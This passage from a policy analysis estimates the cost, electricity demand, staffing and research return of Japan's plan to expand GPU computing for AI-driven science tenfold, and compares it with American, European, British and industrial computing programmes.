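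The next table applies 5 and 10 million yen per GPU to the 13,364 GPUs on the ministry's March list. Speeds are 16-bit peaks without sparsity, and by that measure the listed GPUs total 15.2 exaflops.

| What grows tenfold | GPUs bought | Extra GPUs | At 5 million yen each | At 10 million yen each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | Any | 120,000 | 600 billion yen | 1.2 trillion yen |
| Speed | GB200 | 55,000 | 270 billion yen | 550 billion yen |
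| Speed | Vera Rubin | 34,000 | 170 billion yen | 340 billion yen |
| Speed | FugakuNEXT's planned GPU | 13,000 | 60 billion yen | 130 billion yen |

At the same price per chip, a tenfold increase in the number of GPUs would cost about nine times as much as a tenfold increase in speed using the chips planned for FugakuNEXT. The estimate for increasing the number of GPUs leaves out any discount for buying 120,000 of them and the usually higher price of newer models. It also assumes that all of today's GPUs keep running until 2031. Replacing them would add as much as 130 billion yen.

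The estimates by speed are weak for a different reason, because they depend on the manufacturer's peak figures. The last row also depends on a chip that Nvidia has not finished and whose price is unknown. None of the estimates includes electricity, staff or new buildings.

At 10 million yen per GPU, FugakuNEXT would cost about 140 billion yen. That is plausible, since Fugaku cost about 130 billion. Parliament has voted 46 billion for the new machine, and the August request would bring the total to 74 billion. If the estimate is right, nearly half the cost would still have to come from later budgets.

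The 49.5 billion yen for other shared machines could reduce the plan's dependence on FugakuNEXT. If parliament approved that amount in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, and universities and institutes spent it all on Vera Rubin GPUs, they could buy about 15,000 at 10 million yen each, or 30,000 at Tokyo's price. Total speed, not counting FugakuNEXT, would then be five to nine times the March 2026 level. Money from the fiscal 2030 budget would probably come too late, because a system like Tokyo's takes more than a year to set up.

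Even with FugakuNEXT, the number of GPUs would be only three to four times today's, so MEXT has requested far less than a tenfold rise in GPUs would require.

### Electricity

A 130-kilowatt Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs, so each GPU draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, memory and network. The table assumes that cooling and power-supply losses add a fifth, which is reasonable for a modern liquid-cooled site and optimistic for an old machine room. It also assumes full load all year, so real consumption would be somewhat lower. The assumed electricity price is 20 yen per kilowatt-hour.

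| | Machines alone | With cooling | Electricity bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13,364 GPUs on the March list | About 17 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 3.6 billion yen |
| Fugaku | 30 megawatts | 36 megawatts | 6.3 billion yen |
| FugakuNEXT, at its limit | 40 megawatts | 48 megawatts | 8.4 billion yen |
| Extra GPUs for tenfold speed, as GB200s | 99 megawatts | 119 megawatts | 21 billion yen |
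| Extra GPUs for tenfold number, as GB200s | 217 megawatts | 260 megawatts | 46 billion yen |

The GPUs on the ministry's list together use little more than half as much power as Fugaku. Ten times as many GPUs would need about as much additional power as seven Fugakus use. If that demand were spread evenly over HPCI's 14 institutions, each would need about two-fifths as much power as FugakuNEXT.

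FugakuNEXT alone could provide the tenfold rise in speed for 40 megawatts, if its GPUs perform as planned. GB200s would need two and a half times as much power to reach the same speed, for as long as they ran. This saving is the strongest practical argument for waiting for newer chips, but they arrive in 2030, too late for scientists who need computing in 2027.

A computing centre with a fixed budget has few ways to cover a rise in electricity prices. When prices jumped in 2022 and 2023, some Japanese centres switched off some of their hardware or raised user fees, so researchers got less computing from machines the state had already bought.

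Energy prices in Japan rose again in 2026 after Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz following US and Israeli attacks in February, according to an AFP report in Space War, *Japan passes $19 bn extra budget to ease Middle East war impact*. The June extra budget put 513.5 billion yen into electricity and gas subsidies to help households through the summer. It gave municipalities another 100 billion yen for uses that include helping businesses on extra-high-voltage power. Neither measure gives supercomputer centres dependable help. Each extra 5 yen per kilowatt-hour would add about 2.1 billion yen a year to FugakuNEXT's electricity bill at full load, as much as the whole fiscal 2026 budget for running HPCI.

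In Japan, a customer that needs 2 megawatts or more normally has to take extra-high-voltage power, which requires its own substation. Tokyo's 720 GPUs will probably need between 1.6 and 2.5 megawatts with cooling, so one system of that size can bring a site to this threshold. Large campuses often have such a supply already, but a smaller university might have to build a substation. In the busiest data-centre areas around Tokyo, developers can wait years for a big new connection. The first round of grants went to sites that had power and space or a plan for them, but a programme six times as large would soon run out of such sites.

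### GPU and memory prices

Japanese buyers pay for Nvidia's GPUs in yen, but the price follows the dollar. At the mid-2026 rate of around 160 yen to the dollar, 10 million yen buys about 62,500 dollars' worth of equipment. In 2021, when a dollar cost about 110 yen, the same equipment would have cost 6.9 million yen. An amount fixed in yen can therefore lose a good part of its buying power between the budget request and the order.

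Memory is another risk. Manufacturers have shifted production towards the fast memory that AI chips use, and ordinary server memory became much more expensive from late 2025. University machines need both kinds. Universities also compete for new GPUs with cloud companies that order far larger quantities. Public tenders make this harder, since a university usually has to wait for its budget before ordering.

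### Why one-off money creates lasting costs

A university that buys a machine with a one-time grant must then pay to run it for years. At full load and 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, electricity for Tokyo's system would cost about 270 to 440 million yen a year. By March 2033 the total would be 1.6 to 2.5 billion yen, or 44% to 70% of the grant that paid for the GPUs. These figures exclude maintenance contracts and salaries.

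The universities have to find this money themselves. They can charge for computing time, but RIST pays the charges for HPCI's academic projects with public money, so the state pays more as universities add machines. If universities bought 15,000 more GPUs, gave HPCI 80% of the time and charged Hokkaido University's fee of 56 yen per GPU-hour, RIST would owe them nearly 6 billion yen a year. MEXT requested 2.7 billion yen for HPCI in fiscal 2027, and that also has to cover HPCI's other work. MEXT plans to make wider use of paid access, which would move some of this cost to research grants, but most of those grants are public money too.

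Old machines also bring other costs. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget included 1.1 billion yen for Fugaku to repair a building with damaged outer walls and water leaks, and to pay for backup power, cooling equipment and security. Fugaku will also pass Hanawa's six-year limit in March 2027. For fiscal 2027, MEXT requested 24% more to run Fugaku than in the year before. It did not explain the increase, but age and energy prices are the likely causes.

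Costs will be highest during the move to FugakuNEXT. If RIKEN ran Fugaku and FugakuNEXT at full load for a year to avoid a gap in service, electricity alone would cost about 14.7 billion yen, slightly more than the fiscal 2026 budget for running Fugaku. RIKEN could reduce the bill by shutting Fugaku down in stages, but its users would lose some computing time.

### The 200 specialists

In action item 11 of its March policy, MEXT promised to train at least 200 specialists in using GPUs and similar computing by fiscal 2030. In July the cabinet widened the target to include people Japan "secures" as well as those it trains, so institutions could also meet it by recruiting people who already have the skills. MEXT did not say how many such specialists work at the centres today, or whether the 200 would all be new.

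It also did not describe their jobs in detail, but the work is familiar at any large computing centre. Specialists rewrite parts of a program so that it runs on GPUs, find out why a job is slow, and spread a training run over many machines. They also prepare software containers, manage queues and repair network faults. This work can be more valuable than new hardware. Making a program run twice as fast gives its users the same benefit as doubling the number of GPUs, with no extra electricity.

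The move from Fugaku to FugakuNEXT makes the need more urgent. In fiscal 2025 MEXT started a support centre that helps developers adapt programs to GPUs and introduces researchers and companies to the new methods. A separate programme for scientific software followed in fiscal 2026.

Two hundred people would average about 14 per HPCI institution. Once the announced machines are in place, each person would look after roughly 140 GPUs, which seems manageable. The number of users would be harder to handle, since MEXT wants researchers in every field to use AI, including many who have never used a supercomputer. In an Elsevier survey reported by JST, only 20% of Japanese researchers felt they had received enough training in using AI, compared with 27% of respondents worldwide.

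MEXT listed more money for salaries and better evaluation systems among the reforms Japan needs to keep researchers motivated and help them move between jobs. It also promised clearer career paths and better pay for technical and other support staff. The cabinet likewise called for better evaluation and pay for GPU specialists. Neither MEXT nor the cabinet specified a salary level or a number of permanent posts.

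The shortage is long-standing. Japan had 18% fewer research support staff in 2018 than in 2000, while Germany had 21% more and Britain 34% more, according to MEXT's Osaka slides. Universities judge academic staff largely by their papers, and a specialist who speeds up someone else's program may not be named as an author on the resulting paper. Companies that build AI systems want the same skills and can usually pay more.

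Short contracts add to the problem. Project money typically lasts three to five years, so universities often hire for the same period. Japanese law gives most fixed-term employees the right to ask for a permanent contract after five years, and researchers after ten. Some institutions have let people go shortly before then because they lacked long-term funding for the jobs. A specialist may therefore leave when the machine is ageing and needs the most attention.

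The 200 specialists are one of the cheapest parts of the plan. If each cost 10 million yen a year, including social insurance and overheads, together they would cost 2 billion yen a year. That is about a quarter of FugakuNEXT's estimated electricity bill, and 4% of what MEXT requested for new shared computing in fiscal 2027. But they need funding every year, which a supplementary budget cannot guarantee. Tokyo's new system is also due to open almost four years before the deadline for training the 200, so its first users will have to rely mostly on the staff the university already has.

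## Demand from researchers and the expected scientific return

MEXT expects two grant programmes, SPReAD for small projects and ARiSE for large ones, to turn the new computing capacity into research. In 2026 both attracted far more applicants than the ministry could fund.

### SPReAD and its 15,868 applications

SPReAD grants provide up to 5 million yen for about half a year. Anyone doing research at a Japanese institution can apply, including students. Recipients can spend the money on computing time, data, access to commercial AI models and equipment such as robot arms, but not on salaries. MEXT's *AI for Science萌芽的挑戦研究創出事業（SPReAD）について* (2026) says the scheme is unusually fast because AI changes so quickly that an idea can lose its technical advantage before a normal grant arrives.

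For the first call, the ministry combined peer review with a random draw and interviews by an AI system. It funded 456 of the 15,868 applications, or 2.9%, according to MEXT's *AI for Science萌芽的挑戦研究創出事業（SPReAD）第２回公募の応募状況について* (2026). Each field's share of the awards was within three percentage points of its share of the applications, as one would expect if the draw decided many of the awards.

Outside experts and people commenting online liked the speed and the openness to young researchers, but many found the draw opaque and hard to accept, and thought half a year was too short to produce results. Students also struggled to administer the money, and university offices complained about the paperwork. MEXT used the draw only in the first call. It also promised to explain the role of AI in reviewing more clearly, fund more projects and support promising ones for longer. JST reported that a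 mid-sized programme between SPReAD and ARiSE was under consideration.

The second call drew 17,914 applications. If the ministry makes the roughly 1,000 awards it planned for the year, about 3% of these applications will succeed, as in the first call. Projects from the second call must finish by 5 February 2027, so they will be no longer than those from the first.

### How much of this is demand for computing?

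MEXT reasonably took the response as a sign of strong interest in using AI, but it is weaker evidence of a computing shortage because applicants also wanted money. Japan's main research grants, known as Kakenhi, averaged 2.6 million yen per new project in fiscal 2023 and went to 27% of 85,101 applicants, Univ-Journal reported. SPReAD offered up to twice that amount. Other schemes also drew many applicants. FOREST, which supports unconventional long-term research and has no particular link to AI, accepted 243 of 2,519 applications in 2026, JST announced in October.

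Applicants' plans give a better idea of what they would do with more GPUs. These are the purposes they gave in the second call:

| Purpose | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced data analysis | 4,625 | 26% |
| Building an AI model | 4,350 | 24% |
| Help with discovery or design | 2,926 | 16% |
| Building a dataset for training | 1,700 | 9% |
| Simulation and digital twins | 1,328 | 7% |
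| Adapting an existing model | 1,282 | 7% |
| Automating experiments | 908 | 5% |
| Other or unknown, including testing models | 795 | 4% |

Many of these projects need little computing. The winners in the first call include a University of Tokyo researcher who will use AI to read old records of kidney experiments, and one at Tsukuba who will extract structured information from psychiatric patients' first-visit notes. One GPU, or a subscription to a commercial model, would probably be enough for either project.

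Building a model takes more computing. Suppose all 4,350 applicants with that purpose each needed 4,200 GPU-hours, as much as the materials scientist training an image model in the earlier example. Together they would use about 18 million GPU-hours, half of what outside users would get in a year if owners opened 30% of the GPUs on the ministry's March 2026 list. So even if MEXT funded every model-builder who applied, their needs would justify a substantial increase in shared computing, but far less than a tenfold one.

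The AI interviews with about 15,000 first-call applicants also suggest that computing is rarely the main obstacle. The ministry counted the difficulties that applicants mentioned:

| Difficulty | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Whether AI output is reliable | 36% |
| Lack of skills or knowledge | 19% |
| Not knowing how to start or where to use AI | 16% |
| Computing | 10% |
| Finding collaborators or a team | 10% |
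| Money | 8% |
| Data | 7% |
| Lack of time, or slow processing | 4% |

Some of the computing complaints were about confidentiality rules or the difficulty of getting onto a supercomputer, which new GPUs would not fix. But 10% is still about 1,500 people. HPCI's main call for machines other than Fugaku received only 100 applications for fiscal 2025, so many researchers with modest needs may never apply. People who do not yet use AI may also not know how much computing they will want.

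### ARiSE's 31 projects

ARiSE has a budget of 32 billion yen, more than six times SPReAD's, and runs until the end of fiscal 2028. Its strategic strand has three targets for the next three years: a system that could develop new materials ten times as fast, a foundation model for designing drugs and other biological products, and AI agents that help automate large research facilities. The international strand is open to any field. JST's *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）新規採択課題の決定について* (2026), published on 29 September, gives the selection results. The table shows the ministry's planned grant sizes.

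| Strand | Size of each grant | Applications | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, part 1 | About 3 billion yen | 1 | 1 |
| Materials, part 2 | About 3 billion yen | 3 | 1 |
| Materials, part 3 | About 1 billion yen | 22 | 4 |
| Biology | About 2 billion yen | 35 | 4 |
| Automated facilities | About 2 billion yen | 9 | 2 |
| International | About 0.2 billion yen | 133 | 19 |

One of the largest grants had a single applicant. MEXT had limited the strategic strand to work already being prepared or trialled, so few teams could compete. The international grants are small by comparison, although JST may extend them to as much as 650 million yen each, according to Science|Business' *Support for 20 projects open to international cooperation*.

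Education minister Yoshihiro Seki described three of the winners at a press conference, according to 先端教育オンライン's *【9月29日関芳弘文部科学大臣会見要旨】AI研究の新事業で31件採択* (2026). One team will build a shared AI platform for materials research. Another will train a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. A third will automate measurement and analysis at 11 synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators that produce very bright X-rays.

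JST required applicants to present a reasonable plan for using computing, but announced the winners without saying how much computing they need. Their demand can be roughly estimated from the budget. At the planned sizes, the 31 grants total about 26 billion yen. If the teams spent a fifth of that on commercial H100s, at 300 to 600 yen an hour each, they could run 400 to 800 GPUs continuously for the two and a half years from October 2026. They can also use RIKEN's RIKYU, which has 1,600 GPUs. A few dozen ARiSE teams could therefore use as much computing as thousands of SPReAD projects.

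### Computing for one genome project

The type of work matters even more than the number of researchers. A biology team trying to design a better enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, could use computing in four ways.

Japan could train its own genome model from scratch. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and Nvidia released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter per letter, that training takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.6 million hours on one H100 GPU running at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

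The team could instead fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. Doing this with 10 billion letters of DNA encoding related enzymes takes about a thousandth of the computing.

To learn how the enzymes move, the team could simulate a millionth of a second of motion for each of 10,000 variants, then train a model on the results. Each simulation might take 60 hours on an H100.

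Finally, it could run ten AI agents for half a year to read papers, write analysis code and suggest the next experiment. If each agent processes 50 million tokens a day and a GPU handles 2,000 tokens a second, the agents need about three GPUs running continuously.

| Work | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at 56 yen an hour | What the machine must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 1.6 million | 88 million yen | Thousands of closely linked GPUs for weeks |
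| Simulating 10,000 variants | 600,000 | 34 million yen | Many separate GPUs, at any site |
| Ten agents for half a year | 12,500 | 700,000 yen | A few GPUs that are always on |
| Fine-tuning | 1,700 | 90,000 yen | 16 GPUs for four or five days |

A SPReAD grant would easily cover the agents and the fine-tuning at Hokkaido University's price, but neither of the other two. An ARiSE biology grant could pay for all four, but its holder would find it harder to get enough GPUs in one place than to pay for them. Until FugakuNEXT opens, only ABCI 3.0, RIKYU and Tokyo's new system could train the full model in less than a month, and only if the team had the whole machine to itself.

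Newer chips help least with the simulations, which mostly use 32-bit arithmetic. At that precision, each GPU in a GB200 is only about a fifth faster than an H100, so a tenfold rise in AI performance would do much less for teams that use simulations to produce training data.

The estimate for agents is the least certain and could have the largest effect on total demand. If each of the 17,914 applicants in SPReAD's second call ran ten agents like these, they would need about 52,000 GPUs, four times the number on the ministry's list. MEXT warned in July that agents use far more tokens than ordinary AI tools, especially when they fail at a task. A few projects could also need a lot of computing. According to 王 (2026), *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布*, Peter Suyderhoud of Idaho National Laboratory expects that an American project using AI to design nuclear reactors will process trillions of tokens. Each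 trillion would take about 140,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed here. Heavy use of agents is therefore the most plausible reason researchers might need ten times as much computing, though many would probably use commercial models on companies' own machines.

### The publication targets

MEXT aims for Japan to rank third in fiscal 2035 for AI-related papers among the most-cited 10%, and to rise from tenth to fifth in the share of papers that are AI-related. The policy does not define an AI-related paper or give Japan's current rank on the first measure.

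The target of third place is based on the number of influential papers, which favours countries with many researchers, and the United States and China will be hard to displace from the top two. Japan could reach the other target, fifth place in the share of AI-related papers, because more of its scientists use AI and mention it, even if their results are no better. Both targets are ranks, so Japan could improve a great deal and still miss them if other countries improved faster.

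The 2035 target also leaves little time. A project that begins on FugakuNEXT in 2031 might publish in 2032 or 2033, and its paper would then need a year or two to collect citations. Only work from the machine's first few years can count toward the target, so machines that open in 2026 and 2027 could matter more than their size suggests.

### Does more computing lead to better research?

Studies of other countries mostly find that researchers with more computing do better, but it is hard to show that computing is the reason. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) compared US universities with and without a supercomputer on site. Having one was associated with more efficient research in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but not in computer science or economics. Results for biology were mixed.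 The study predates the current use of GPUs, and the surprising result for history suggests that having a supercomputer on site is partly a sign of a well-run or wealthy university.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Yuexing Hao et al., 2025) examined 6,517 papers on foundation models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing received more citations. But the sample leaves out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of GPUs, so it could understate the benefit of computing. Groups with many GPUs also tend to have more money and better-known members, which could account for some of the extra citations.

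The gains from using AI at all look larger. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. These figures probably overstate the effect, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The researchers also found that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower. Wider use of AI could therefore help Japan meet its publication targets while making its science less varied.

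Work on Japan's ABCI and Fugaku supercomputers provides clearer evidence that more computing improves AI models than that it improves science. Researchers at what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo and at AIST used ABCI to continue training Meta's Llama 2 models on Japanese text. The resulting models, called Swallow, kept getting better at Japanese tasks as the team used more GPU time to train them on more data, up to 100 billion tokens.

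For AI research, the type of machine can matter more than its size. A group of universities and companies used 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes to train Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 380 billion tokens, and released it in 2024. The project gave them experience of training a model from scratch, but 500 H100s could do the same amount of arithmetic in about two days.

AIST also gives young researchers free time on ABCI. AIST's *2024年度活動報告* covers 24 projects, each of which received 3 million yen and mentoring from a leading researcher in addition to the computing time. This combined support makes it impossible to tell how much ABCI contributed.

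SPReAD's unpopular random draw could provide much better evidence. If MEXT kept a list of applicants who lost only because of the draw, it could compare their later papers with the winners'. If 20% of the losers published AI-related work within two years, the ministry could reliably detect a difference of just over five percentage points with 456 winners and a large comparison group. This comparison would measure the effect of the whole grant, but records of what winners bought would help separate the effect of computing from the rest. Because reviewers score every HPCI proposal, the ministry could also compare projects that just won computing time with those that just missed it.

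### Data, skills and time

Faster computers speed up only the computing part of a project. If a team spends a fifth of its time running calculations or waiting for them, computing ten times as fast shortens the project by 18%. To cut research and development time to a tenth in important fields, as the ministry hopes, scientists would have to speed up nearly everything else as well.

For many teams, the slowest part of the work is getting data. In its March policy, the ministry states that data quality is at the core of AI for Science. Applicants to SPReAD described how laborious it is to label data by hand, and new fields where no dataset exists. The enzyme team could fine-tune its model in less than a week, but might need months to make and test the enzymes the model suggests. An automated laboratory would probably help such a team more than a larger share of a supercomputer.

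Training is another limit. In the Elsevier survey of more than 3,200 people in 113 countries, 20% of Japanese researchers felt adequately trained in using AI, compared with 27% overall, and 26% thought their institution governed AI well, compared with 32% overall. These gaps may not mean much, because if about 100 respondents were Japanese, chance alone could produce a difference of seven percentage points in training. But the low level of training is a problem even if Japan is no worse than other countries.

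Japanese academics also have little time to learn. University teaching staff spent 46.5% of their working hours on research in 2002 and 32.9% in 2018, according to MEXT surveys. Teaching, administration and, in medicine, patient care take up most of the rest.

In response, the ministry plans to offer courses for researchers in every field and at every career stage, and to train 3,000 people in more advanced uses of AI. It also started a community for SPReAD winners, with sessions for beginners and help in finding AI specialists to work with. For ARiSE, JST requires each project to have two leaders, one from AI and one from the field that will use it. For data, the ministry is relying on its planned automated laboratories and labelling tools.

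These measures fit the problems applicants described, but they are small. The 3,000 people would be fewer than a fifth of those who applied to SPReAD's first call. AI agents could fill some of the gap by writing code and preparing data for researchers who lack the skills or the time. That would make computing more valuable to these researchers. They would still have to check the results, though, and reliability was the worry SPReAD applicants mentioned most.

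## Comparison with other countries and with industry

If MEXT multiplied the number of GPUs by ten, Japan would have about 134,000 for research in 2031, fewer than the 176,160 that the US Department of Energy's laboratories already had in February 2026. But if MEXT multiplied computing speed by ten, Japan would exceed the laboratories' February 2026 speed, because Japan's GPUs are newer on average.

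The table lists public programmes in the units their governments or suppliers use. The Japanese, American and European counts are provisional figures that MEXT presented in Osaka in March 2026. The British figures come from the UK government's compute roadmap of July 2025, and the Korean figures from an Nvidia announcement in October 2025.

| Programme | Present capacity | Planned capacity | Date of plan | Unit | Who may use it |
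|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, main research machines | 13,364 | Tenfold, or 134,000 if counted in GPUs | March 2031 | GPUs | Researchers nationwide, for part of the time |
| US Energy Department laboratories | 176,160 | At least 110,000 more | 2026–27 | GPUs | Outside researchers on some machines, weapons scientists on others |
| EU AI Factories | At least 69,200 | No total | – | GPUs | Researchers, start-ups and small companies |
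| EU AI gigafactories | None | About 400,000 | No date | GPUs | Companies and researchers, on terms still open |
| UK AI Research Resource | 21 | 420 | 2030 | Exaflops of "AI performance" | Researchers and small companies |
| South Korea, government purchases | 13,000 in a first phase | Up to 50,000 | No date | GPUs | Companies, universities and institutes |

The European count is the least reliable. The machines with published sizes account for only about 55,600 of the GPUs, and MEXT did not explain the other 13,600. One of those machines, France's Alice Recoque, uses an AMD chip that was not yet on sale when MEXT drew up the list.

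### The American laboratories

Three machines have 82% of the American GPUs: Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory (63,744), El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore (43,808) and Frontier at Oak Ridge (37,632). El Capitan and its predecessor Sierra, which together have 35% of the American GPUs, do classified work on nuclear weapons. University scientists can't apply for time on either machine the way they can through HPCI.

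The main American national laboratory supercomputers for open science are Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter, a smaller machine at Lawrence Berkeley. Together they have 107,520 GPUs, eight times as many as the machines on Japan's list. A tenfold increase would give Japan more GPUs than these three machines have, but not more than the laboratories' total. The American count leaves out university supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation, so it understates what academics there can use.

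The US Energy Department is adding machines for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. Only one of the machines is known to be running.

| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | Chip | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 | AMD MI355X | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 | Nvidia Blackwell | Due in 2026, no sign that it has opened |
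| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | Nvidia Blackwell or Vera Rubin | Expected around 2027 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Not published | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Expected in September 2027, for nuclear simulation |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Not published | Nvidia Vera Rubin | No date, open to unclassified research |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Not published | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028 |
| Tara, Minerva and Janus | Argonne | Not published | Nvidia | No date |

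On 20 November, Amir reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) that Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, so Equinox was presumably not yet in service. In May, gentic.news had described Equinox as still being set up. The sizes of Equinox and Solstice come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NNSA (2026), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced the chips for Mission and Vision. Discovery will not be available to users until 2029, according to Verdict.

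MEXT put the Genesis total at "500,000 or more" GPUs, with a question mark. The figure is a guess, because only about 114,000 of those GPUs belong to machines of known size. The other six machines would have to supply nearly 390,000 between them, though MEXT expected several to be small or medium-sized.

Lux gives some idea of how the Americans will share this capacity. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs it. Each node has eight GPUs, so the Genesis half comes to 14 million GPU-hours a year. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). If the projects shared that half equally, each could run about five GPUs all year.

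Paying users must buy at least 175,000 node-hours (1.4 million GPU-hours) for six months, over 300 times what the materials scientist in the earlier example needed. Hokkaido University charges by the hour, which would suit a single laboratory far better.

### Older chips and different precisions

The American laboratories bought most of their GPUs earlier than Japan did. Frontier's GPUs date from 2022, and Sierra's 17,280 V100s from 2018. The next table compares the machines by the manufacturers' peak 16-bit performance without sparsity, as in Japan's list. The European row covers only running machines of known size, and the British row covers only Isambard-AI in Bristol, which provides nearly all of the 21 exaflops.

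| | GPUs | Compared with Japan | 16-bit peak | Compared with Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13,364 | 1 | 15 exaflops | 1 |
| US Energy Department laboratories | 176,160 | 13 | 122 exaflops | 8 |
| – of which Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter | 107,520 | 8 | 70 exaflops | 4.6 |
| EU AI Factories | 54,100 | 4 | 37 exaflops | 2.4 |
| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.4 | 5.4 exaflops | 0.4 |

The average GPU on Japan's list is about 1.6 times as fast as the average American one. A tenfold increase would bring Japan's computing speed to 152 exaflops, a quarter more than the American laboratories had in February 2026. FugakuNEXT alone should reach 150 exaflops.

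Japan would still be well behind the United States at double precision. In the Osaka slides, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora have a combined peak of 6.8 exaflops, while the target for FugakuNEXT is 2.6 exaflops. The American laboratories bought these machines mainly for simulation, so comparing them with FugakuNEXT at 16 bits overstates Japan's relative position.

OLCF rates Lux at 40 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 0.317 in double precision. Lux reached 0.22 exaflops on Linpack, the test used for the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and placed 14th in the November list.

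The published figures for Solstice also need converting. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 20 petaflops per GPU, which matches a Blackwell chip's speed at 4 bits with sparsity. The later figure from gentic.news, 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone, is based on Vera Rubin chips and works out at 50 petaflops each, also a 4-bit speed. At 16 bits without sparsity, Solstice would reach about 250 exaflops with Blackwell chips or 400 with Rubin chips.

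Counting GPUs can also miss a country's largest machine. China returned to the top of the Top500 in June 2026 with a machine that reached 2.198 exaflops without GPUs, according to *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026). It was still first in November. China had kept its flagship machines off the list for years, so it may have other unlisted machines, and no comparison with Chinese research computing is reliable.

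### Multiples and absolute sizes

Britain plans a twentyfold increase, compared with Japan's tenfold, but starts from about a third of the computing. Its starting figure of 21 exaflops is consistent with the performance of Isambard-AI's chips at 8-bit precision with sparsity. On the 16-bit scale, Britain would go from 5.4 exaflops to about 108, and Japan from 15 to 152. Japan would still have more in total, but Britain would have roughly 30% more per head because its population is little more than half of Japan's. The comparison slightly favours Japan, because MEXT's list includes other university machines and the British programme does not.

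In the United States, Solstice and Equinox would have eight times as many GPUs as Japan's whole list. They would increase the Energy Department's GPUs only 1.6-fold, because the department already has so many.

Japan could nevertheless narrow the gap. It now has about an eighth of the American laboratories' 16-bit speed. If FugakuNEXT and the four university projects go as planned, and the American laboratories add only Solstice and Equinox, Japan would have 30% to 40% of their speed. But they should have their machines several years earlier, and Discovery, Mission and Vision would widen the gap again. Retiring Frontier and Aurora would narrow it only a little, because the newer machines are much faster.

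MEXT described the European gigafactories as four sites with about 100,000 GPUs each and a total budget of 20 billion euros, for which 76 companies had applied. With chips as fast as the GB200, the sites would total about 1,000 exaflops at 16 bits, more than six times Japan's target. The budget equals 50,000 euros per GPU, close to the 10 million yen per GPU that MEXT first allowed for its university grants. Because the gigafactories are partly industrial projects, they are better compared with what Japan's industry ministry is funding.

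### Noetra and the companies

On 16 July 2026, two days after the cabinet repeated the tenfold target, Nvidia and Noetra, a new Japanese company, announced a machine with twice as many GPUs as all the listed research machines combined. Noetra will use about 27,500 Rubin GPUs to develop AI models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Its 44 investors include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Construction is due to start in April 2027, and the machine is due to begin operating in June 2028, at least a year and a half before FugakuNEXT does.

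According to NVIDIA (2026), the industry ministry backs the project, which needs 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with FugakuNEXT's limit of 40 megawatts before cooling. The market research firm IDC (2026) put the ministry's wider programme at 1 trillion yen, with 387.3 billion in the first year. That is about four times what MEXT requested for research computing in fiscal 2027, although the industry ministry's money also pays for developing the models.

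IDC estimated that Noetra's machine would be at least 30 times as fast as ABCI 3.0 at 8 bits, with only 4.5 times as many GPUs. At 16 bits it would be about 18 times as fast, with a peak of 110 exaflops. A single industrial machine would therefore be seven times as fast as all the machines on MEXT's research list combined.

If the industry ministry reserved a tenth of the machine for academic research, scientists would gain 11 exaflops, nearly three-quarters of what the research list provides now. The ministry has a reason to consider this because it shares responsibility for the tenfold target. Nvidia wrote that organisations across Japan would get access to the new environment, but neither company's announcement includes terms for university researchers. Other companies already sell computing to these researchers. SoftBank (2025), for instance, planned to offer a large Nvidia cluster to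 research institutions as well as businesses.

Noetra is small compared with the leading American developers. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that his company xAI was training models on about 230,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is more than all the Energy Department laboratories had seven months later, and companies have built larger clusters since. This growth is already affecting public research machines. The November 2026 Top500 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) linked this to AI data centres taking up new hardware.

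### Which research needs a machine this large

Japanese scientists would need a cluster on this scale mainly to train a very large general-purpose model from scratch. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, over 50 times as many as training the genome model Evo 2 took. The table assumes that each machine runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak and is used only for this training.

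| Machine | GPUs | Genome model | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's new system | 720 | 3 weeks | 3.3 years |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 10 days | 1.6 years |
| Noetra's machine | 27,500 | 14 hours | 1 month |
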